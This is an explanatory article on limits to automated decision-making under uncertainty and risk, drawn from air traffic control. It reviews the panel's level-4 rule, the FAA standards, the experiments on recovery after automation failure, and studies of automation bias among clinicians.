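# Limits on automated decisions according to uncertainty, complexity and risk

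## What is the proposed limit on automated decisions?

Automation means giving a machine some or all of a job that a person used to do. A limit on automated decisions applies to one part of that job, choosing an action, and sets how far the machine may go before a person has to decide. Under such a limit, a machine might collect all the facts, work out what they imply and recommend an action, but have no authority to take it.

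The proposal comes from air traffic control. In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic system, was under pressure to handle more flights in the same airspace, and automation looked like a way to do it. The FAA asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, to convene a panel on human factors (the study of how people work with machines). *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the panel's report, favoured a good deal of automation. But where a task is uncertain and risky, it recommended that the machine suggest an action and the controller make the decision. Designers of driverless cars, medical equipment and AI agents now face the same choice.

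### Four stages and ten levels

Suppose two airliners are at the same altitude, on courses that will cross in a few minutes. First, a person or a machine gathers information about their positions, headings, speeds and flight plans. The second step is analysis, which involves projecting the two tracks forward and finding that the aircraft will pass too close. The third is decision and action selection, in which a person or a machine chooses one course of action, such as climbing one aircraft, turning the other or slowing one down. Finally, someone carries out the action by giving a pilot a clearance, which is an instruction or permission to fly in a certain way.

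Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated these four stages in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The panel had used three, with gathering and analysis lumped together. (The paper is a refinement of the panel's work and shouldn't count as independent support for it: Wickens had chaired the panel and Parasuraman had co-edited its report.)

The stages are separated because a machine can do a great deal at one and almost nothing at another. According to the National Research Council panel, a highly automated information system filters data, sends each item to the people who need it, converts raw data into something usable (such as a time to collision), attaches confidence estimates, cross-checks its sensors and answers users' requests. A system could do all six well for the two airliners and still leave the choice between a climb and a turn entirely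 to the controller.

For the selection stage, the panel used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. Here is the scale with the two airliners filled in.

| Level | What the machine does | With the two airliners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The controller works out a manoeuvre alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | It lists every manoeuvre that would keep the aircraft apart |
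| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends turning the northern aircraft right; the controller decides |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The controller accepts the turn and the machine transmits it |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It transmits the turn after a countdown unless the controller stops it |
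| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It transmits the turn and reports it on the controller's screen |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The controller has to query the system to learn of the turn |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Its software determines which turns the controller hears about |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The controller has no part in it |

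The panel put its upper limit at the step from level 4 to level 5, which is smaller than it looks. At levels 2 to 4, the panel let the controller carry out the chosen action by speaking the clearance over the radio or by relaying the machine's suggested clearance to the cockpit with a single keystroke. For the controller, a level 4 system with this one-keystroke relay is hard to tell apart from a level 5 system that waits for an approving keystroke. The panel also cautioned that the levels are qualitative and relative, not measured steps, a point that later critics of such scales have made much more forcefully.

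### The panel's rule

The National Research Council panel recommended high levels of automation of decision and action selection for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk. For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, the panel wrote that such automation "should not proceed beyond the level of suggesting a preferred decision/action alternative". This limit is level 4, and a designer may choose a lower level.

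The rule covers only the selection stage. In the preceding recommendation, the panel asked for reliable, high-level automation of information and for decision aids that help controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft. A machine could handle most of the work of resolving the conflict between the two airliners under the rule, as long as it only recommends an action.

The panel explained the difference between low and high risk with two actions that air traffic controllers routinely perform. In a handoff, a controller passes responsibility for an aircraft leaving their sector of airspace to the next controller. An automated decision to do this has easily predictable consequences and relatively low risk. In a clearance, the controller transmits an instruction to an aircraft. If a machine does this, the consequences are less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow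 the instruction incorrectly. The computation behind a clearance need not be harder than the one behind a handoff, and the difference in risk comes from what can happen after the machine has acted.

The panel used the words "uncertainty", "risk" and "complexity" rather loosely, so it's worth fixing what they mean.

Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, which can be about the situation (is the radar position right?), the effect of an action (will the pilot turn?) or what people want (would the airline rather take a delay or a detour?). The panel's clearance example is about the effect of an action.

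Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defined risk as the probability of an error multiplied by the severity of its consequences. A handoff that goes wrong once in a hundred attempts and takes a telephone call to fix carries less risk than a clearance that goes wrong once in a hundred thousand attempts but may destroy two airliners. This definition already includes some of the uncertainty, since not knowing whether the pilot will comply raises the probability of an error. It doesn't include uncertainty about the probability itself. A designer may have a good estimate of how often pilots misread a clearance in normal weather but no idea how often they do so in a kind of emergency that has never occurred.

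Task complexity is how many interacting elements, options and changing conditions a decision has to take into account. In the opening chapter of its report, the National Research Council panel proposed an upper bound "in terms of task complexity and risk", but later on the same page it made the bound depend on uncertainty. The final recommendations left out complexity and kept uncertainty and risk. The panel also used complexity in its discussion of emergencies, where the complexity of the airspace means the number of possible responses, which affects how quickly a controller can take over from a failed machine.

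The wording also leaves out mixed cases, such as a risky task with well-understood consequences or a very uncertain task with little at stake. The recommendation covers only tasks that are low in both uncertainty and risk or high in both. However, the panel wrote in the opening chapter that tasks with higher uncertainty belong at lower levels of automation, which suggests that uncertainty alone is enough to trigger the limit. It gave no threshold for uncertainty or risk.

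### The argument from recovery

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave the reasoning behind the rule in its most explicit form. Put as steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some conditions will always defeat the automation. Components break, other people and other systems behave erratically, and nobody can predict the future reliably, so there will be cases in which even a very good machine chooses wrongly.
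2. The designers expect a person to notice those cases and recover from them.
3. A person recovers worse after the machine has been making the decisions. Such a person knows less about the current situation, checks the machine less and gradually loses the skill of deciding.
4. When a decision carries high risk, a failed recovery is very costly.

High-risk decisions should stay at a moderate level of automation. For a controller choosing between a climb, a descent and a turn, the proposed limit is level 4.

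The easiest of these claims to accept is that some conditions will always defeat the automation. The National Research Council panel noted that a reported reliability of, say, 0.997 estimates an average, and that for probabilities so close to one, the spread around the average tends to be very large compared with the chance of failure. It is also extremely hard to quantify the reliability of software or of the people who work with it. Some failures are never listed because nobody thinks of them. A construction worker with a backhoe once cut the power to the New York facility that handles approaching and departing aircraft, and the panel doubted that any analyst would have foreseen this, let alone estimated its probability.

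Expecting a person to recover the system when automation fails is a design choice. The National Research Council panel made that choice openly. Its central premise was that public safety requires a system in which the controller can intervene, and even take manual control, when software fails or the environment behaves unexpectedly.

As for the claim that automation weakens recovery, in 1998 it was largely a prediction. The panel reasoned about time. Call the time between a failure and the resulting harm the available time, and the time a controller needs to respond properly the recovery response time. Safety then depends on the margin:

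margin = available time − recovery response time

Automation can both reduce the time a controller has to respond and increase the time the controller needs. The panel expected automation to raise capacity and so put aircraft closer together, which leaves less time before they lose safe separation. Denser and more complex traffic also makes it harder for the controller to keep track of the situation, while manual skills decline with disuse. The panel assumed that a controller with less awareness and skill responds more slowly. As an invented example, a controller who has 90 seconds and needs 40 has 50 seconds to spare. If the available time falls to 60 seconds and the response time rises to 55, only 5 seconds are left.

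Those numbers describe one controller, and response times vary between controllers. The panel warned policy makers that a safety model based on the median response time can have very different implications from one based on the slowest. If half of all controllers recover within 40 seconds and the slowest take 100, a design that allows 60 seconds gives the median controller enough time but not the slowest.

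The panel regarded some loss of skill with disuse as a nearly universal finding, but said that the size of the loss in air traffic control was not well known. It asked for experiments on how people respond to rare emergencies. Researchers have since run many experiments on whether automating the choice damages recovery.

### Why better machines do not settle the matter

The argument from recovery can hold even if the machine makes better decisions than the person. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a machine picks the wrong manoeuvre once in 10,000 conflicts and an unaided controller does so once in 1,000. If the machine suggests a manoeuvre and the controller decides, the controller catches nine in ten of the machine's errors. If the machine acts and the controller watches, the controller catches only five in ten. Uncaught errors then come to one in 100,000 conflicts when the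 machine suggests and one in 20,000 when it acts. The machine is equally accurate in both designs, so leaving the decision with the controller is five times safer entirely because the controller catches more of the machine's errors.

A fuller comparison would have to count how often a controller rejects a good suggestion and substitutes a bad manoeuvre. In this example, the advantage is gone if that happens more than once in 25,000 conflicts, assuming a controller who only watches never does it. The argument therefore depends on how often people catch the machine's errors at each level and how often they add their own, both of which have to be measured.

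The conclusion depends on the expectation that a person will recover from the machine's mistakes. If nobody will catch those mistakes at any level, a limit cannot protect the ability to catch them, and the question becomes whether the person or the machine makes less harmful mistakes when left alone.

The National Research Council panel's view of human ability fits this reading. It noted that controllers are poor at detecting unexpected and infrequent events, tend to see what they expect to see, and have trouble extrapolating complicated trajectories and holding things in working memory. The panel wouldn't have listed these weaknesses if it believed people were simply better at the job. Controllers' difficulty detecting rare events is a good reason not to make them pure monitors of a reliable machine, but it is also a reason to doubt that a controller who reviews suggestions all day, nearly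 all of them correct, will catch the one that isn't.

The panel also argued from relative ability. It held that people can clearly outperform automation on problems that call for creativity or for knowledge from a distant field. It also judged in 1998 that systems that learn were "not far enough along for operational use". Those judgements were about the machines of the time, so a limit that rested on them would weaken as machines improved. The argument from recovery is more durable. A better machine fails less often, which reduces the risk, but it also gives the person less practice and less reason to pay attention.

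### Exceptions and the burden of proof

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens allowed high levels of automation for some risky decisions. One exception covers emergencies that leave a person no time to respond. Their example was a nuclear reactor, in which certain serious faults cause control rods to drop into the core and stop the reaction without waiting for an operator. The other covers systems in which nobody expects a person to step in when the automation fails. An ordinary lift works this way; no attendant stands by to take over the choice of floor. These exceptions come straight out of the argument. Where a person could not or would not recover anyway, keeping that person in practice buys nothing. (How little time counts as no time is a harder question, and time-critical systems raise it constantly.)

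For other high-risk decisions, the three authors treat the upper limit as a default that a designer can overturn with evidence. The designer has to show that letting the machine decide will not cause the loss of situation awareness (a person's current knowledge of what the system is doing and will do next), complacency and decay of skill that make recovery fail.

Two years earlier, the National Research Council panel had set a longer list of similar conditions. A design above level 4 would have to prevent loss of vigilance, situation awareness, operational skill, teamwork and communication. It would also have to counteract complacency, allow recovery from failure, and provide a way to resolve the conflict if aircraft had already come too close. The panel applied these conditions to automation "above this level" in its concluding chapter, but to automation "at or above this level" in its summary.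 Under the summary's wording, even a level 4 machine, which only makes suggestions, would need safeguards against complacency.

The stricter wording has some merit, because the panel plainly worried about level 4 as well. It advised designers to have the person carry out the action by hand or by voice once the machine has narrowed the choice to a few options, and especially when it suggests only one, to encourage the operator to review the recommended decision. Someone who has to say "turn right heading zero nine zero" into a microphone has at least put the instruction into words. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended the advice to high levels of decision automation. If a designer chooses such a level despite some risk, they wanted a person to help carry out the decision, as one more chance to spot a bad choice.

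The panel applied the same idea to the cockpit. Data link sends controllers' messages to aircraft as text, and a designer could easily let those messages go straight into the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along its route. The panel recommended requiring the pilot to actively load any message that bears directly on control of the aircraft. Only experiments can show whether an extra action of this kind makes people think or just adds a step.

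### The rule in the FAA's design standard

The FAA, which had asked for the panel's advice, wrote the rule into its own requirements. It had had a human factors guide for the designers of its equipment since 1996, but *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003), compiled by Ahlstrom and Longo, explains that a guide lacked the weight of a standard. The agency therefore replaced the guide with this standard.

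Clause 3.11.8 of the FAA standard, "Automation of high-risk actions or decisions", repeats the panel's sentence almost word for word and cites only the panel's report. A note adds that designers can use high levels of automation for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk.

The FAA's changes were small but not trivial. The panel had limited "automation of decision and action selection", but the FAA wrote only "automation". A literal reader has to infer from the title, and from the reference to suggesting an alternative, that the clause doesn't limit information systems. The FAA also left out the conditions under which the panel would have considered a higher level of automation, and the exceptions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had published three years before. It did address time pressure elsewhere in the standard, where it wrote that automation should not be able to veto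 a user's action unless the user has too little time to decide. The FAA gave no test for deciding which tasks are uncertain and risky enough for the limit to apply.

The FAA stated the limit with "should", which in standards usually marks a recommendation. It used "shall", which marks a binding requirement, for two closely related clauses. Automated systems shall not remove the user from command, and they shall not depend so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has eroded, that people can no longer recover safely from an emergency. The FAA therefore required the purpose of the limit but only recommended the limit itself. This makes sense if the real reason for the limit is to keep recovery possible, since the level of automation then matters only because it affects recovery.

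The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) keeps the rule as clause 5.1.11.7, in the same words, including "should", but drops the note about low-risk tasks. The 2003 edition had already told designers not to automate functions that people perform better. In 2016 the FAA added examples of these functions a few lines before the rule: "recognizing complex patterns and dealing with uncertain or ambiguous information". The rule doesn't need this argument from relative ability, and pattern recognition is a poor example to rely on today.

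The rule may not remain in the standard. The FAA commissioned the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, to revise the automation chapter, and Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021) produced a full draft in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*. They kept the table of ten levels but dropped the clause on high-risk decisions and the binding requirement that people must still be able to recover. Neither has a new number in their checklist of old and new clauses, and neither is among the items they set aside for other documents.

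The draft drops the limit and gives gentler guidance instead. Decision aids should assist human decision makers, not replace them, and should offer a recommendation as long as it is at least 70% reliable. A designer could accept a figure that low only if a person checks each recommendation. The draft is only a proposal, and the FAA's web page for the standard still cites Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), the edition that contains the limit.

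## Do people recover worse when the machine has chosen the action?

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens knew of only one experiment that tested their argument directly, published by Crocoll and Coury in 1990. Participants did an air defence task with an imperfect computer aid that either reported an aircraft's status or recommended what to do about it. Wrong recommendations harmed their performance more than wrong status reports did.

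One laboratory task is weak support for a rule about air traffic control, but a study of pilots a year later provided better evidence. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display with a description of the icing, and nine had a command display with instructions for responding. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the designer can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

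Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found much the same in 2007, with 18 participants and a military targeting task. One aid only organised the information. Three others helped with the choice by listing the options, narrowing them down or recommending one. When the aids were right 80% of the time, errors by any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than errors by the information aid. At 60% reliability, the information aid's errors were damaging too.

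The aids in these three experiments did no more than recommend an action, which the National Research Council panel's limit permits. The early experiments are therefore good evidence that a machine's poor choice can make a person's decision worse, but much weaker evidence on whether the limit should fall between recommending an action and taking it.

### The lumberjack hypothesis

Wickens gave the general pattern a name, the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree stands, the harder it falls. More automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. (In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens added that a display which makes the automation's workings visible can soften the fall.)

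The main test of the idea is a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 18 earlier experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues summarised and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Three of these four researchers had published the meta-analysis with another colleague.

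The analysts counted one system as more automated than another if it worked at a higher level within the same stage, automated a later stage, or both. In the example of the two airliners, a system that finds the conflict ranks below one that also recommends a turn, which ranks below one that transmits the turn. The method cannot rank a system that does a lot of analysis and a little selection against one that does a little analysis and a lot of selection, but none of the 18 experiments included that comparison.

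Then they ranked the systems on measures such as situation awareness. Two systems tied unless the original experimenters had found a statistically significant difference between them.

Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Take every possible pair of systems in an experiment. A pair counts for agreement if the more automated system also scored higher, and against it if the more automated system scored lower. Tau is the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of pairs, with a correction for ties. It runs from +1 (the rankings match) to −1 (one is the reverse of the other). Suppose an experimenter compares three systems, and the only significant finding is that people do worse with the most automated one than with the other two. Two pairs count against agreement and one is a tie, so

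tau = −2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82

The analysts averaged tau across experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p | How the experiments split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | .0005 | 12 up, 3 flat, 1 down |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 | 5 down, 3 flat, 1 up |
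| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 | 5 down, 4 flat, 2 up |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 | 6 down, 4 flat, 2 up |

The evidence for the routine benefit is solid. The costs are less certain, because only about half of the experiments that looked for a loss of awareness or of manual performance found one. The analysts treated the workload result as a weak trend just short of significance, but the evidence is probably weaker than that. Their t statistic of −1.284 across 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11, not .056.

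Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. The most automated system gets the same rank whether it makes people two seconds slower or makes them crash. The analysts used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. They didn't give large experiments more weight than small ones. The table shows a designer the usual direction of the effects, but not how much less safe a higher level of automation is.

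"Returning to manual control" here means only that the automation has broken down completely and the person has to do the task by hand. The argument for the limit is at least as concerned with a machine that keeps working but chooses wrongly. The table includes those cases under situation awareness, because the analysts counted following bad advice without noticing as a sign of poor awareness. This makes the awareness row more relevant to the limit than its name suggests. It is also weaker evidence about the mechanism, because it is somewhat circular to infer lost awareness from people's errors and then use lost awareness to explain those errors.

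### Where the damage begins

The meta-analysis is best known for its conclusion that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the machine takes over some or all of the choosing. In the six experiments that compared automation of information analysis with automation of action selection, the average tau for routine performance rose to +.68, and the average tau for return to manual control fell to −.90.

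The correlation of −.90 rests on only two of the six experiments, with taus of −1 and −.816, because the other four didn't measure return to manual control. Both experiments came from the Berlin group of Manzey and Onnasch, two of the analysts. The analysts also looked for the boundary after they had seen the overall results, so it's better to treat it as a promising hypothesis that two experiments support.

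A plausible explanation for worse recovery is the generation effect, in which people remember material better when they have produced it themselves. An air traffic controller who works out a turn has to think about where both aircraft are and where they're going. A controller who reads a suggested turn can skip that step, and then knows less when the machine stops.

If this is right, recovery starts to suffer when the machine begins to recommend actions, one step before the panel's limit. The analysts cautiously advised keeping people involved to some extent in both choosing and carrying out actions where return to manual control is a serious concern. They also doubted the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because each step up seemed to add some risk and they saw no level that brought the benefits without it.

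### Recommending compared with acting

Testing the panel's limit itself requires comparing a machine that recommends with one that acts. Tatasciore and colleagues did this in a simulated submarine task, where participants tracked and classified nearby vessels. Some received recommended classifications, some had a machine that classified the vessels itself, and some had no automation. Late in the task, the automation got a classification wrong.

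Automatic action did not reduce people's situation awareness compared with no automation, and they could still do the job by hand afterwards, which goes against the lumberjack hypothesis. However, they were less likely to notice the wrong classification than people who had been getting recommendations. This matters for the panel because people have to notice a failure before they can use their skills to correct it.

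In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants a simulated air traffic control task. One aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts by hand, while a more automated aid resolved conflicts itself. Participants had one aid or both, and the automation failed once.

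| Aids present | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with automatic resolution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Automatic resolution | (baseline) |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Automatic resolution | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

The worst result came from the least automated system. Bowden and colleagues attribute this to people relying on the highlighting to decide where to look, and so overlooking a conflict that it didn't mark. The panel's rule would allow that highlighting, and even encourage it, while blocking automatic resolution of risky conflicts. At least in this task, the rule would have led a designer towards the failure that people were most likely to miss.

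In the same experiment, when the highlighting kept working, people noticed a failure of automatic resolution 23.6 seconds sooner than those without highlighting. That is a lot of time in air traffic control, almost half of the 50-second margin in the earlier invented example. So an independent source of information can make up for some of what people lose when the machine acts automatically, provided the same fault doesn't disable both.

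### Awareness and skill

Loss of situation awareness is the usual explanation for poor recovery. This is plausible, and *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. But the association doesn't show that losing awareness causes poor performance, because a hard scenario could lower both.

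The link from automation to awareness is less consistent. Automation frees attention, which a person can use to watch the system more closely or to do something else. That would explain why awareness rose with automation in two of the 11 experiments and fell in five. Results also conflict within the nuclear industry. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. With the more automated procedures, operators performed better and had less mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment, described next, found that awareness rose.

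The evidence on loss of manual skill is weaker still. Most of these experiments used tasks that students can learn in a few hours, so their participants had no long-practised skill to lose. Return-to-manual tests measure how well someone takes over after a period of watching, rather than how much skill they have lost. These experiments would not have detected the loss of skill that the panel feared among controllers, so the panel's worry could still be correct.

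### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

The longest dispute over the lumberjack hypothesis is about experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The analysts did not record a loss of situation awareness or worse manual recovery in any of the four.

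That is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but the four experiments are not strong evidence of safety either. One had six participants and another had three in each condition, so finding no difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. The meta-analysis scored a third, Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, only for routine performance, where more automation helped. The comparison therefore leaves out the pilots' losses under wrong commands, which are some of the best evidence that experts are vulnerable.

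Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed operating crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room, using operating procedures at four degrees of automation, from manual upwards.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) described the scenario in a rejoinder to their critics. For about 30 minutes, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to respond by closing a block valve. A disturbance then occurred elsewhere in the plant, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown. Each event brought the relief system into use and exposed the stuck valve again.

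Measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for 30% of the variation in the scores. This was contrary to the lumberjack hypothesis, which predicts that crews with more automated procedures will know less about the plant and handle the fault worse. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, response time or handling of the fault. However, Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), which presents the same results, reports that crews rated their cooperation with the automation as worse, and their out-of-the-loop problems as greater, at higher degrees of automation.

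Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most important is that the failure, a stuck valve, was in the plant and not in the procedure system, which never recommended a wrong step or hid a critical fact. One would expect a working aid to help people manage a fault in something else.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the stuck valve left the conditions for the next step unmet, so the automation could not continue. They argue that for operators, a loss of support is a failure whichever component caused it. This is a reasonable account of what failure looks like in a real plant, and the experiment shows that automated procedures needn't stop a crew from dealing with a broken valve. But the limit on automated decisions is mainly meant to guard against a machine that chooses the wrong action, and no crew in the experiment faced that situation.

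The second objection concerns the awareness measure. After the scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues argued that an operator could know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the questionnaire was a practical substitute for an eye-tracking measure, which had correlated at about .5 with an established awareness test in two studies. That correlation supports the eye-tracking measure more than the questionnaire. The critics have the stronger argument here, although Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the meta-analysis from the critics' own side had defined awareness just as loosely.

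Wickens and colleagues also thought eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to this objection is much stronger. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which raised the statistical power to .94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no significant difference in response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70).

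The fourth objection was that the researchers had dismissed the crews' own complaints. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that unfamiliar technology or a dislike of automation could produce the same ratings. That is true, but experienced operators may notice that they are losing track of what a plant is doing before their performance suffers, and one set of scenarios might not reveal the difference.

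Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. This does little to weaken the evidence against the half of the hypothesis that concerns failures. In an earlier experiment on a French simulator, routine performance improved with automated procedures, while performance under failure stayed the same. However, most of those participants were engineers working alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system.

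Neither side changed its position. In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered all five points and kept their conclusion. Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, later objected, among other things, that the order of the scenarios might have affected the results. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order, and that crews still varied a great deal in whether and when they thought of the block valve, even though the same kind of fault recurred.

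### What is known about experts in real work

More basically, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt whether "degree of automation" means anything definite in a working plant. In a 1998 experiment from their research programme, specialists had sorted six realistic nuclear scenarios by level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the automatic devices and operators had done, they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. Similarly, some airlines wrote policies around a fixed ranking of automation levels, then dropped the ranking because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fall into a single order.

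This makes it risky to apply a result about "high automation" in one system to another. The panel's distinction still has some use, because one can usually tell whether a machine recommended a particular turn or transmitted it.

The failures in the experiments also differ from many failures at work. Loft, one of Bowden's co-authors, concedes that most experimenters, including Loft, make the automation fail at random a fixed number of times. Participants therefore have little chance to learn when to distrust it, whereas Loft has seen experienced people in aviation and defence learn in which situations their equipment fails. Experts might therefore recover better than the laboratory results suggest. But people often miss a first failure and do better on later ones, so an experiment with several failures in one session can make recovery look easier than it is with a machine that fails once in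 a career.

Experimenters also haven't covered the range of failures. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of 164 driving studies by Kanaan and Donmez, who found only two with what they call a systemic failure. An example is a faulty sensor feeding bad data to automation that otherwise works as designed, which is how both Boeing 737 MAX crashes began.

Wickens and colleagues point out that aviation accident reports often list lost awareness as a possible cause. Those reports are good evidence that professionals can lose track of an automated system, but they can't show how many of the accidents a lower level of automation would have prevented, or how many others it would have caused.

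For experts, the case for a limit at exactly level 4 is still largely untested. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots performed worse when an aid that could only recommend actions gave them wrong recommendations. Jamieson and Skraaning's crews coped well with much more automation, but that automation never chose a wrong action.

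## Do people catch errors in decisions they must approve?

A limit at level 4 leaves the decision with a person. This prevents harm only if the person rejects the machine's bad suggestions. The pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study were free to reject them but did not do so reliably.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, the software monitoring the two airliners might fail to detect that their tracks cross, and the controller, relying on it, might miss this too. In a commission error, someone follows the machine's advice although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. For example, the software might recommend turning the northern aircraft right, towards a third aircraft in plain view on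 the radar, and the controller might relay the turn.

An upper limit on action selection addresses only commission errors. It can't do much about omissions, because a machine that has raised no alert has made no suggestion for anyone to reject. (The people in Bowden's experiment who overlooked conflicts that the highlighting hadn't marked were making omission errors.)

### Clinicians given wrong advice

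Much of the recent evidence on commission errors comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors bad advice about cases with known answers, without harming patients.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants had 30 seconds per photograph to decide whether the eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. They then saw the same photographs in a different order, with probability scores that supposedly came from an AI. A researcher had made up the scores, which pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and the wrong one for three.

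Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 images but fell from 41% to 25% on the three. Participants who had correctly diagnosed one of those three on their own went on to give a wrong answer 54% of the time. Some of them might have changed their answer on a second look anyway, but 54% is a large share. Their confidence on these images averaged 3.2 out of 6 both times, so they had no drop in confidence to alert them.

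A real model's mistakes have a similar effect. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using written case records. For each patient, the clinician decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. Clinicians who saw a set of AI predictions that were nearly all wrong made the right decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI. Random guessing would also have scored 50%, because each decision was whether or not to treat. Clinicians who saw the predictions treated 55% of the conditions that patients didn't have, compared with 40% without AI, and failed to treat 41% of the conditions that patients did have, compared with 31%.

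Teaching doctors about AI doesn't stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% and the other group 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases, so the loss on the three with planted errors was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

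People might catch either fewer or more errors in daily work than in these experiments. The made-up eardrum AI was wrong on one image in seven, and the altered ChatGPT on half of the cases. Nobody would install a conflict-resolution aid that unreliable, but people check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, so they might catch an even smaller share of a good aid's errors. On the other hand, a doctor may take more care over a living patient than over a written case. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which the researchers looked for signs that physicians were adopting an AI's assessments wholesale. A classifier could barely tell the notes of physicians who had the AI's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the AI, though they could have written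 original notes and still missed its mistakes.

### How much experience helps

One remedy might be to have experts approve the decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and a simulated AI. The AI's first ten suggestions about mammograms were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table compares the results with those of the eardrum and respiratory failure experiments.

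| Experiment | Compared with | Less experienced, given wrong advice | More experienced, given wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues | No advice | Students: 35% to 17% | Doctors with 11 or more years: 56% to 36% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct advice | Inexperienced radiologists: 79.7% to 19.8% | Very experienced radiologists: 82.3% to 45.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | No advice | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants: down 18 points | Physicians: down 10 points |

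Experience helped only to a limited extent. In the eardrum experiment, the most experienced doctors lost slightly more points than the students did (20 against 18) and finished ahead only because they had started with higher scores. The best result for experts comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation held steady.

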